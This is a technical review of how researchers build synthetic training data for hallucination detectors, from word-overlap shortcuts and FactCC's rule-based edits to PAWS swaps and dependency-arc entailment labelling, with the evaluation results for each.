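# Synthetic training data for hallucination detectors: deleted spans, nearest-neighbour sentences and synonym pairs

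## What a hallucination detector decides and why its training errors are manufactured

A hallucination detector is a program that takes a source text and an output text and decides whether the source supports the output. The source is the text that the output should be based on, such as a news article for a summary, retrieved passages for an answer, or a sentence for its paraphrase. The output usually comes from a language model. It is supported if the source implies it, and unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not contain it. Many detectors return a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the user picks the threshold at which an output counts as unsupported.

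If the source sentence is "The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation", the output "The museum reopened on Monday" is supported. "The museum reopened on Tuesday" is not supported, and neither is "The museum reopened on Monday with free entry", even if entry was free.

### Support by a source and truth about the world

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, represents a detector as a function d(x, y, E) of a request x, an output y and the available evidence E. The detector measures faithfulness if E is a supplied text, and factuality if E is knowledge of the world at some date. An output can be true without being supported by its source, and it can also be faithful to a source while repeating its mistake.

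A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London does not give the year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary gives it as 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss this case in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* and consider such additions acceptable in a summary as long as they are true. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) are stricter in *TRUE* and accept only what the source contains, partly because people disagree more about what is true in general than about what a given text contains. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of nearly 18,000 hand-annotated responses from six language models, is also strict, but it separately tags unsupported statements that may be true so that users can exempt them.

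The detectors in this literature mostly follow the strict definition, which counts unsupported content as a hallucination even if it is true. How often this flags true statements depends on who wrote the output. For the best summarization system that Maynez and colleagues tested, more than 90% of the hallucinations were also false, so missing support was a good sign of error. But 76.9% of the journalists' summaries also contained something that the article did not support, and the researchers presumed these summaries to be factual.

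Maynez and colleagues also introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, which most later work uses. In an intrinsic error, the system misreads the source. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article mentions both Khan and the office without making that claim. In an extrinsic error, the system adds content from outside the source, as when another system gave the candidate the first name Nigel. Extrinsic errors were far more common, appearing in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries, depending on the system, against 16.9% to 19.9% for intrinsic errors. Niu and colleagues likewise found that their models added baseless information much more often than they contradicted the passages they were given. A training set made up only of misreadings would therefore leave out most of the errors annotators found in both studies.

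Detectors also differ in how much text they judge at once. In one *RAGTruth* example, a model answers a question about preparing for an ultrasound, using a passage that recommends weeks 20 to 32 for 3D scans and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The answer gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. A detector that judges whole outputs marks the entire answer as unsupported, one that judges sentences marks the sentence about 3D scans, and one that judges spans marks the few words with the wrong range. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, judged even smaller units: single dependency arcs, the labelled grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject.

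Verdicts on small units show the user where the error is, which a single verdict on the whole answer cannot do. A program can also combine them into a verdict on the whole answer. However, annotators agree less often on small units. Two annotators of the same *RAGTruth* response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on the spans.

### From entailment to a trained classifier

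Hallucination detection takes its labels from research on textual entailment, also called natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers there call the source the premise and the output the hypothesis. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking for three new ones, one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, puppies running to catch a stick as neutral and pets sitting on a couch as a contradiction.

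Workers could use what they knew about the world, for instance that dogs are animals. Detection also allows this, since Maynez and colleagues do not count a paraphrase or a valid inference from the document as a hallucination. Background knowledge may connect the source to the output but may not supply new content, such as the year of an election.

A hallucination detector merges the neutral and contradiction labels into one, unsupported. This loses the difference between a false statement and an unfounded one, but it settles some awkward cases. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they describe different events, but in both cases the first does not support the second.

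Detectors usually learn these labels with a sentence-pair classifier built on a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns each word of a text into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established this approach in *BERT*. They first trained the encoder on books and Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In one, the network predicted the 15% of word pieces that had been hidden, using the context on both sides. In the other, it predicted whether one passage really followed another.

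Fine-tuning then adapts the encoder to the task at hand:

1. The program joins source and output into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between the texts. An extra vector on every word piece records which text it belongs to.
2. The encoder processes the whole sequence at once. Every layer lets each word draw on every other word in both texts, so that "Tuesday" in the output can interact with "Monday" in the source.
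3. A new output layer takes the final vector C of the classification marker and computes softmax(CWᵀ), where W is a table of weights with one row per label. The result is a probability for each label.
4. Training lowers the loss, −log p(correct label), by adjusting W and all the encoder's weights together over many labelled pairs.

In the smaller BERT model, C has 768 entries, so the W of a two-label detector adds only 1,536 weights to the network's 110 million. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built their detector this way in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, with a full news article as the source and one summary sentence as the output. They used the full article because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of it and a pronoun in one sentence may refer to a name in another.

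*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that squeezing the comparison into the marker's vector discards useful information held in the other word vectors. Detectors that label words or spans avoid this problem by applying the output layer to each word's own vector. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a span detector on *RAGTruth*, using a newer encoder that accepts longer texts. In all these designs, a detector can lower its training loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it involves comparing the two texts, so the choice of training pairs is unusually important.

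### How researchers score a detector

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when most examples have the same label. Across the 11 datasets that Honovich and colleagues assembled, the share of supported outputs runs from 10.2% to 81.6%, so a program that flags everything would be 89.8% accurate on one dataset and 18.4% on another. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported examples and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so a program that flags everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

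F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). Its value depends on which label is the target. In Goyal and Durrett's test of word relations, always answering "supported" gave 72.7% accuracy and an F1 of 84.2, because "supported" was the target. The same strategy would have an F1 of zero if "unsupported" were the target.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random unsupported example a higher risk score than a random supported one, and guessing yields 0.5. A user still has to choose a threshold, and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns in its full title that AUROC doesn't predict accuracy.

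A detector with good balanced accuracy can still raise more false alarms than correct ones when unsupported outputs are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsupported, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the supported outputs and 90% of the unsupported ones. It catches 18 of the 20 unsupported outputs and raises 98 false alarms.

### Why labelled natural errors are scarce

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues report that all their results can be replicated in at most an hour on a single specialised processor. Prompting a large language model to act as the judge requires no training, and *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) calls this approach effective but prohibitively expensive to deploy. The bottleneck for a small detector is the supply of labelled pairs. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that natural errors, those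 a system makes in its ordinary work, are infrequent and unpredictable, vary across models, and are costly to annotate.

The frequency of hallucinations varies widely between datasets. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 real conference peer reviews against the submitted papers and found 20 hallucinations, or about 1.7%. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a test in which language models search databases for insights, counts statements that were true but that the data did not support. Their average share was 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In *RAGTruth*, by contrast, annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of all responses.

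Much of the difference in hallucination rates comes from the systems. On the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of those from Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. For later models, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Weak systems therefore provide many errors, but these may not resemble the errors of the stronger systems that people want to check.

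Labelling also costs money. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour, had two of them label every response and added a third review where the two differed considerably. Rykov and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, estimate that span labels for the question-answering part of that dataset alone cost about $3,000, against $535 for having GPT-4o label their own dataset. A well-funded laboratory could afford either sum, but it would have to pay again for every new task, system and language. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala to English, still names the scarcity of naturally occurring labelled errors as a significant challenge. Using another model to label errors lowers the cost of marking each one but does not make errors more common.

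Paying more people doesn't guarantee good labels either. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing, found the agreement too low to rely on, and annotated 931 development examples and 503 test examples themselves. They cite earlier work that needed twelve annotations per example to reach acceptable agreement. Labelling individual relations between words is even harder. Goyal and Durrett note that annotators would have to understand grammatical labels and isolate the meaning of each link, and that sometimes the question has no clear answer.

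### What synthetic errors offer

A synthetic error is an unsupported output, or part of one, that researchers make on purpose, usually by changing correct text. Kryściński and colleagues saw volume as the main attraction, because once the program that makes the changes exists, more examples cost almost nothing. Researchers can also control the kind of error and its difficulty. Qiu and colleagues, who built a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs this way, asked language models for obvious, moderate and subtle errors. The edit also provides the label. Whoever changed "Monday" to "Tuesday" knows that the output is wrong and which word makes it wrong, so span labels, the most expensive kind to buy from annotators, are free. These advantages depend on the edit changing the meaning as intended and the result resembling something a real system would write.

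Goyal and Durrett used three recipes that recur throughout this literature. Applied to the museum sentence, with an invented neighbour standing in for one from a corpus, they give the following pairs:

| Recipe | Source | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span deletion | The museum reopened on Monday. | The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. | "after a two-year renovation" is unsupported |
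| Nearest-neighbour pair | The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. | The museum reopened on Friday after a brief closure. | the whole output is unsupported |
| Synonym pair | The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. | The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year refurbishment. | the whole output is supported |

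## 2018 to 2019: word swaps and rule-based edits

Entailment research had already produced hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) used classifiers trained on such pairs to detect hallucinations in summaries, and found that they worked poorly.

### Entailment models on generated summaries

Falke and colleagues first had crowd workers check three summarization systems' summaries of 100 news articles for errors. One system made errors in 8% of its summaries. The other two, which reworded the articles more freely, made errors in 25% and 26%. Many errors joined a subject and an object from different parts of a sentence. For example, one article reported that Prince George would soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth, but the summary had Prince George giving birth to "her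 second child".

The researchers then used entailment models to choose among alternative summaries of the same article. They scored a summary S with n sentences as

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, sⱼ) is the model's probability that article sentence d implies summary sentence sⱼ. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average because every summary sentence needs support. On the test articles, choosing summaries this way with an entailment model called ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

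To find out why, they built a simpler test from 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher entailment probability, so guessing scores 50%. Five entailment models scored between 57.4% and 67.6%, and crowd workers scored 83.9%. In one pair, the source described a home "built for former australian prime minister malcolm fraser" that had opened for inspection after his death. The incorrect sentence said that the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT gave the correct one a higher probability.

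Falke and colleagues suggested that the models fell short because they had learned from kinds of text other than news and tended to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. Better encoders later closed most of the gap without training on synthetic errors. Goyal and Durrett reported 82.0% in 2020 for a newer encoder fine-tuned on ordinary entailment data, and *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT passed the crowd workers' score. Such encoders were not available in 2019, and several groups worked on the training data instead.

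### The word-overlap shortcut

A classifier using the word-overlap shortcut treats any sentence built from the source's own words as implied by the source. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) illustrate this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with the output "The actor paid the judge". The shortcut is right if the source is "The judge was paid by the actor" but wrong if it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

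Training on ordinary entailment data encourages this habit. McCoy and colleagues searched the training part of MNLI, which has 392,702 crowd-written pairs from several genres, for outputs that used only words from the source. The shortcut gave the right label in 2,158 of these cases and the wrong one in 261. In 133 of the 261, the source had a negation and the output had none, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A classifier can get those 133 right by adding a rule about negation and keeping the shortcut for everything else.

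To test whether classifiers had learned the shortcut, the researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on the half where the shortcut works but mostly scored below 10% on the other half. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. Linguists who took part of the test averaged 97%.

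The failures seem to come more from the training data than from the networks. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar template pairs to the training set, about 8% of its original size, most of the failures disappeared. But some of the improvement was narrow. In one run, they left out passive sentences that imply the output and kept those that do not. BERT then misclassified every example of the omitted kind, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive source means "not entailed".

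A detector with this tendency is poorly suited to summaries, because correct and incorrect summary sentences both take most of their words from the article. In Falke and colleagues' pairs, an incorrect sentence may differ from its source only by a missing modifier such as "half of".

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built training data to counter the shortcut in paraphrase identification, a related task where a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but have different meanings. Existing data had few such pairs. Among 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 had identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases.

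Zhang and colleagues created pairs with different meanings by swapping words:

1. A tagger marks each word's part of speech and identifies the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template, such as "flights from [place] to [place]".
2. The program groups the sentence's words and phrases by tag, so that New York and Florida are both candidates for either place.
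3. A search fills the template from left to right, using each candidate once. At every step it keeps the 100 partial sentences that a language model rates as most probable.
4. The program accepts the best new sentence s′ if log P(s′) ≥ log P(s) − 3, where s is the original and P is the language model's probability. This removes most of the nonsense that random swapping would produce.

Only about 3% of the sentences yielded an acceptable swap. To make pairs with the same meaning, the researchers translated sentences into German and back into English (back-translation). They took the five best German translations of each sentence and the five best English versions of each translation, then kept results that shared nearly all their words with the original. One result moved "in 1953" from the end of a sentence about a team's tour to the beginning.

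Annotators then repaired or rejected clumsy swapped sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The researchers kept pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The raters found that 33% of the swapped Quora pairs and 12% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs still meant the same thing, so a rule that labelled every swap as a change of meaning would have been wrong that often. Back-translation was more dependable, with 95% of its pairs judged to be paraphrases.

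The finished PAWS dataset has 108,463 pairs. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary Quora pairs was 90.5% accurate on such pairs but only 33.5% accurate on the Quora part of PAWS. Since 31.3% of the PAWS pairs there are paraphrases, calling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS accuracy to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged. A simple model that largely ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%, so the new data helped only classifiers that could represent differences in word order.

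Zhang and colleagues also produced 656,000 pairs that no human checked, labelling every swap "different" and every back-translation "same". Training on these before the human-labelled Wikipedia pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9%, and a weaker recurrent network's from 71.1% to 80.8%. So labels assigned by rule were useful despite their errors, at least as a supplement to human labels. In 2020, Goyal and Durrett's experiments included a competing training set made with a cruder form of word swapping.

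### FactCC: a million edited sentences

Kryściński and colleagues used rules to generate all their training labels. They studied the output of summarization systems and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. One system confused a quadriplegic man with his mother, Nyia Parler, and another dated the video game Space Invaders to 1970 when the article said the late 1970s. They wrote edits to imitate such mistakes and named the resulting detector FactCC.

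Their program picks a random sentence from a news article in the CNN/DailyMail collection and pairs it with the whole article. It labels both the unchanged sentence and a back-translated paraphrase of it as supported. It then applies the meaning-changing edits to both versions and labels the results unsupported. Because paraphrases appear under both labels, a detector cannot predict the label from paraphrasing alone. Finally, the program adds random noise to the training sentences without changing their labels.

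| Edit | Original wording | Edited wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | unsupported |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | unsupported |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | unsupported |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | unsupported |
| Back-translation | badges his department has handed out | badges issued by his department | supported |
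| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted | unchanged |

For entity and number swaps, a tagger finds the names and numbers in both the sentence and the article, and the program replaces a random one in the sentence with another from the article. The wrong name therefore appears in the article, so a detector cannot catch it just by checking whether it is there. The program swaps people, places and institutions only with one another, and dates and other numbers only with one another. Because it can replace a person with a place, it called one coach Bordeaux, an error that a reader might suspect without seeing the article.

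The pronoun edit replaces a gendered pronoun with another of the same grammatical type, such as one possessive with another. The negation edit adds "not" or "n't" to an auxiliary verb, or removes an existing negation. Back-translation goes through French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. The noise step randomly duplicates or deletes words, because summarization systems sometimes produce such slips and the detector should not classify them as factual errors.

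Any of these labels could be wrong. In the paper's example of a back-translated paraphrase, "the picture" that a prosecutor's office released becomes "photos", but the label is still "supported". Random deletion could also remove a word such as "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence that keeps its "supported" label. Kryściński and colleagues accepted this risk to get more training data. They generated 1,003,355 training pairs, 50.2% of them unsupported, and fine-tuned BERT on them.

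### First results against entailment models

The 503 hand-labelled test pairs contain real output from ten summarization systems, excluding sentences too garbled to read. The researchers used their development pairs to choose the best version of the detector during training, so natural errors played a small part in building it.

For comparison, Kryściński and colleagues trained the same BERT model on MNLI and on FEVER, a collection of fact-checking claims. The scores below are balanced accuracies, first from the 2019 version of the paper and then from the version published in 2020. The later version added a test on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with heavily reworded one-sentence summaries.

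| Training data | CNN/DailyMail, 2019 version | CNN/DailyMail, 2020 version | XSum, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 51.51% | 51.39% | 59.92% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 52.07% | 52.07% | 55.23% |
| Rule-based edits (FactCC) | 74.15% | 72.65% | 54.11% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the detector trained on synthetic errors scored more than 20 points higher than the two trained on human-written claims, which did little better than guessing. The exact size of the lead is uncertain. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 85% of the FactCC test data is supported, which leaves only about 75 unsupported sentences, so each one changes balanced accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point.

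The comparison also put the detectors trained on entailment data at a disadvantage. Kryściński and colleagues removed all neutral examples from MNLI and FEVER before training, which left contradictions but no examples that merely added information. The detectors were also tested on whole articles at once after training on much shorter texts. Laban and colleagues showed that source length can matter a lot. They compared every article sentence with every summary sentence and, as Falke and colleagues had done, averaged the best matches. On the FactCC test set, an entailment model used this way scored 83.8%, compared with 75.9% for FactCC in their own run.

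Splitting the text and training on newer data each improved the scores. Across six test sets, splitting raised the average score of a model trained only on MNLI from 56.4% to 70.3%. A model also trained on VitaminC, a newer entailment dataset, averaged 72.1% with or without splitting. The near-chance scores of 2019 therefore reflect how researchers trained and used entailment models at the time, and are weak evidence that models learn something from rule-based edits that they cannot learn from entailment data.

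Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs allow a fairer comparison because each source is a single sentence. FactCC ranked the correct sentence higher in 70.0% of the pairs and BERT trained on MNLI did so in 67.9%, a difference of about eight pairs.

### The case for rules and the assumption behind it

Kryściński and colleagues favoured rule-based edits partly for their low cost. They also argued that an edited article sentence looked much like a summary sentence, because summarization systems of the time mostly copied or lightly paraphrased single sentences and short passages. The method needs only unlabelled articles, which researchers can take from the same domain as the summaries they want to check. From their CNN/DailyMail results, they concluded that for summaries close to their source, synthetic data from the right domain is better than human-labelled data from a related task.

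The program also records where each sentence came from and which words it changed. Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version, FactCCX, which highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspicious words in the summary. With these highlights, crowd workers took an average of 178 seconds per example instead of 225. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

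This approach assumes that a detector that spots the edits will also spot a summarizer's own mistakes. Goyal and Durrett (2021) stated this assumption explicitly in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* and found that it failed on XSum. The XSum results above had already cast doubt on it, since FactCC scored 54.11%, below the MNLI model it had clearly beaten on CNN/DailyMail.

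Kryściński and colleagues had expected this reversal. The people who wrote the MNLI and FEVER claims reworded freely, whereas no edit in the FactCC recipe combines several article sentences into one. In the FactCC training data, a supported sentence copies or closely paraphrases an article sentence, and an unsupported one usually differs from such a sentence by a single edit. A detector can do well on this data by finding the matching sentence and looking for a changed word. That method also works for summaries that mostly copy, but it helps little when a correct summary shares no sentence with its article.

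The edits also leave out some kinds of error. Entity and number swaps take their replacements from the article, so they never introduce a name or figure from outside it. Yet Maynez and colleagues found that added content was the most common kind of error on XSum. Kryściński and colleagues inspected FactCC's mistakes on summaries and found that most involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to express as rules for editing a sentence.

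## 2020: judging single word relations, with data from a paraphrase model

The FactCC rules produce only the kinds of error that their designers wrote into them. In 2020, Goyal and Durrett instead took errors from a paraphrase model. They had it reword sentences, then labelled the doubtful parts of its weaker outputs as unsupported. These outputs are often only partly wrong, so Goyal and Durrett needed a detector that could judge parts of a sentence. They called theirs dependency arc entailment (DAE).

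### Dependency arcs

A program called a dependency parser finds the arcs of a sentence. Each arc runs from a head word to a child word that depends on it, and its label names their relation. DAE classifies every arc of the output separately. Suppose the source is "The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation" and the output has "Tuesday" instead of "Monday":

| Head | Child | Relation | Correct verdict |
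|---|---|---|---|
| reopened | museum | subject | supported |
| reopened | Tuesday | modifier with "on" | unsupported |
| reopened | renovation | modifier with "after" | supported |
| renovation | two-year | adjective | supported |

The table leaves out the arcs to "the", "a", "on" and "after" because Goyal and Durrett ignored eight types of arc that add little to the meaning, including those for punctuation, articles and auxiliary verbs. They used a style of parsing that includes the preposition in the label of the remaining arc, so the labels still distinguish "on Monday" from "after Monday".

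An arc counts as supported if the source implies the relation between its two words. Events and people in the output are assumed to match those in the source unless there is direct evidence that they do not. For example, if the source describes a military takeover and the output mentions a "military coup", the arc from "coup" to "military" is supported.

A source that implies a sentence must imply all its arcs, but the reverse does not always hold. After the article-like word "every" is removed, "Every museum reopened" has only the arc linking "reopened" to "museum", and a source saying that one museum reopened seems to support it. Goyal and Durrett acknowledged that arcs do not mark negation or quantity. They relied on the encoder to capture these, since its vector for each word also reflects the surrounding words.

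### From arc scores to a sentence score

The encoder first reads source x and output h together, as in an ordinary sentence-pair classifier. For each arc a, the program then joins three vectors end to end:

rₐ = [v(head); v(child); v(label)]

The first two are the encoder's vectors for the head and child words in context. The third represents the arc's label, which the same encoder converts into a vector without context. Each has 768 entries, so rₐ has 2,304. A single output layer turns it into probabilities for the two labels:

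p(y | a, x) = softmax(W rₐ)

Training uses the usual classification loss, computed only on arcs that have a label, so an example can be useful even if the labels of some arcs are unknown. In a 2021 version of the detector, Goyal and Durrett dropped the label vector and kept only the two word vectors.

To score a whole output, they averaged the probabilities that its arcs are supported:

F(h, x) = (1/|d(h)|) Σₐ Fₐ(a, x),

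where d(h) is the set of arcs in the output and Fₐ is the probability for one arc. This departs from their own definition, under which one unsupported arc makes the output unsupported and the lowest score should decide. They tried taking the lowest score, found it "very unstable" and switched to the average.

Averaging hides errors in long sentences. If the "Tuesday" arc scores 0.05 and the other three score 0.95, the average is 0.725. With eleven good arcs instead of three, it rises to 0.875. This matters little when choosing the better of two similar outputs, but it makes a threshold for yes-or-no verdicts hard to set. For these verdicts, Goyal and Durrett returned in 2021 to the strict rule that a summary fails if any arc is unsupported.

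A strict rule catches more errors but raises more false alarms. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) split an output into claims and flag the whole output if the source contradicts any claim at least as strongly as it supports that claim. On news summaries, their detector caught 96% to 100% of the unsupported outputs, depending on the language model that extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its alarms were right. The same entailment classifier applied to whole texts caught 52%, and 83% of its alarms were right.

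An arc such as "reopened → Tuesday" is not a sentence, so an ordinary entailment classifier cannot take it as input, and DAE needed its own training data. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by extracting short facts with a subject, a predicate and an object, which an existing entailment classifier can check as text. One version of the system finds these facts by applying 35 rules to dependency parses. If an answer says a mushroom is cultivated in "northern China" and the source mentions only China, the system first checks "cultivated in China" and then "cultivated in northern China". Only the second check fails, so the system marks "northern".

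### Labelling a paraphrase model's outputs

Goyal and Durrett started from *ParaNMT-50M* (2017), a collection of more than 50 million English sentence pairs made by machine-translating Czech sentences into English. They treated the second sentence of each pair as a correct, or "gold", paraphrase of the first, although they knew the machine translation had introduced some errors. They took the paraphrase model from *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020), where they had trained it on a filtered part of the same collection.

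They used 20,000 pairs and processed each in the same way:

1. The paraphrase model rewords the source x in ten ways, ranked from the best output h₁ to the worst, h₁₀.
2. A parser extracts the arcs of the source, the gold paraphrase h* and the outputs.
3. Every arc of the gold paraphrase gets a positive label (supported).
4. In the three lowest-ranked outputs, an arc gets a positive label if it also occurs in the source or the gold paraphrase. If it occurs in neither of them but does occur in h₁, it stays unlabelled. All other arcs get a negative label (unsupported).
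5. The best output also becomes a training example, but only with its positive arcs.

The rule rests on the assumption that the model's best output is usually right and its worst outputs often contain errors. Unlabelled arcs are a precaution, because something new in a good output may be a valid rewording or a mistake.

Take the museum sentence as the source again, with these invented paraphrases:

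- **Gold:** The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year refurbishment.
- **Best output:** The museum reopened to visitors on Monday after a two-year renovation.
- **Low-ranked output:** The museum reopened to visitors on Monday after a 24-month refurbishment of the roof.

The rule labels the arcs of the low-ranked output as follows:

| Arc | Where else it occurs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| reopened → museum | source and gold | positive |
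| reopened → Monday | source and gold | positive |
| reopened → refurbishment | gold only | positive |
| reopened → visitors | best output only | none |
| refurbishment → 24-month | nowhere | negative |
| refurbishment → roof | nowhere | negative |

The last label is right because the source does not mention a roof, but the one above it is wrong because 24 months is two years.

Each source yields five training examples: one from the gold paraphrase, one from the best output and three from the lowest-ranked outputs. The 20,000 pairs produced about 100,000 examples with 520,000 labelled arcs, roughly 70% of them positive.

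Paraphrases imply each other, so the data contains few outputs that follow from the source without restating part of it. For example, "Howard is a political representative of Australia" follows from a sentence calling John Howard the Australian prime minister, but does not paraphrase any part of it. Goyal and Durrett accepted this gap, arguing that paraphrases are closer than other inferences to what a summary should contain.

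### How good the labels are

To check the labels, Goyal and Durrett annotated the arcs of 100 sentence pairs, 20 with gold paraphrases and 80 with generated ones. Their labels matched the automatic ones 82% of the time, which they took as a sign of high quality. But most arcs are positive, so some agreement is likely by chance. If the manual labels were 70% positive, like the automatic ones, the two sets would agree 58% of the time by chance alone.

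The disagreements were mainly of two kinds. Some supported arcs had negative labels because the output used a synonym, or replaced a name with a pronoun when it changed the word order. This kind of mistake, which includes the "24-month" arc above, can occur whenever a valid rewording appears in a low-ranked output but not in the gold paraphrase. Valid rewordings may well be common in low-ranked outputs. In the earlier paraphrase work, an automatic similarity check rejected only 12.7% of the outputs of a standard model and 15.9% of those of a model designed to reorder phrases. The check could miss a small factual error, but these low rates suggest that most outputs stayed close to their source.

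The other mistakes were positive labels on arcs that matched the source exactly but appeared in the wrong context. For example, if the source is "The museum denied that the director resigned on Monday", every arc in the output "The director resigned on Monday" also occurs in the source, so the rule would label them all supported. This resembles the word-overlap shortcut, with matching arcs instead of matching words.

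Goyal and Durrett added synonym pairs to the training data to address the missed synonyms. They used the resulting detector in the ranking tests below.

### Accuracy on held-out arcs

Before adding the synonym pairs, Goyal and Durrett compared several methods on 22,000 arcs that they had labelled by the same rule and kept out of training. ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced, did slightly better than BERT:

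| Method | Accuracy | F1 for "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "supported" | 72.7% | 84.2 |
| Answer "supported" if the source has the same arc | 74.2% | 78.1 |
| DAE with BERT | 86.9% | 91.0 |
| DAE with ELECTRA | 88.4% | 92.1 |

The labelling rule marks every arc that also occurs in the source as positive, so the second method should fail only on rewordings that the gold paraphrase confirms. ELECTRA scores 14 points higher than this method, which shows that the detector learned to accept many such rewordings.

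ELECTRA was worse at finding errors than its accuracy suggests. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it classified about 93% of the supported arcs correctly, but only about three quarters of the unsupported ones. The errors on supported arcs also help explain why taking the lowest arc score worked badly. If a detector wrongly rejects 7% of supported arcs and its mistakes are independent, a correct output with ten arcs has a roughly even chance of containing at least one false alarm.

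A detector also scores higher on this test if it repeats the rule's mistakes. If the 100 checked pairs are typical, a detector that always agreed with Goyal and Durrett's manual labels would score about 82%. ELECTRA scored higher, so it had probably learned some of the errors in the labels.

### Ranking natural errors

The 373 summary pairs of Falke and colleagues gave a check that did not depend on the labelling rule.

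| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Question answering (QAGS) | 72.1% |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 72.3% |
| Share of output arcs found in the source | 74.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 78.3% |
| ELECTRA trained on MNLI | 82.0% |
| DAE with ELECTRA | 83.6% |
| Crowd workers | 83.9% |

QAGS generates questions about a summary and compares the answers it finds in the summary with those in the source. Counting shared arcs, which requires no training, did better than QAGS and the BERT entailment model.

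DAE came within about one pair of the crowd workers, but it beat the best entailment model by only about six pairs. Differences in training can matter more than that. The BERT entailment model that Falke and colleagues trained scored 64.1% on the same pairs, eight points below Goyal and Durrett's version. Goyal and Durrett's results support DAE more for its reliability than for its peak accuracy. They reported that the ELECTRA entailment model, at its best point during training, ranked summaries better than DAE ever did. However, they chose the final version by its accuracy on MNLI, which peaked at a different point. The ELECTRA model's ranking accuracy fluctuated widely while its MNLI accuracy rose steadily, whereas DAE's ranking accuracy was more stable.

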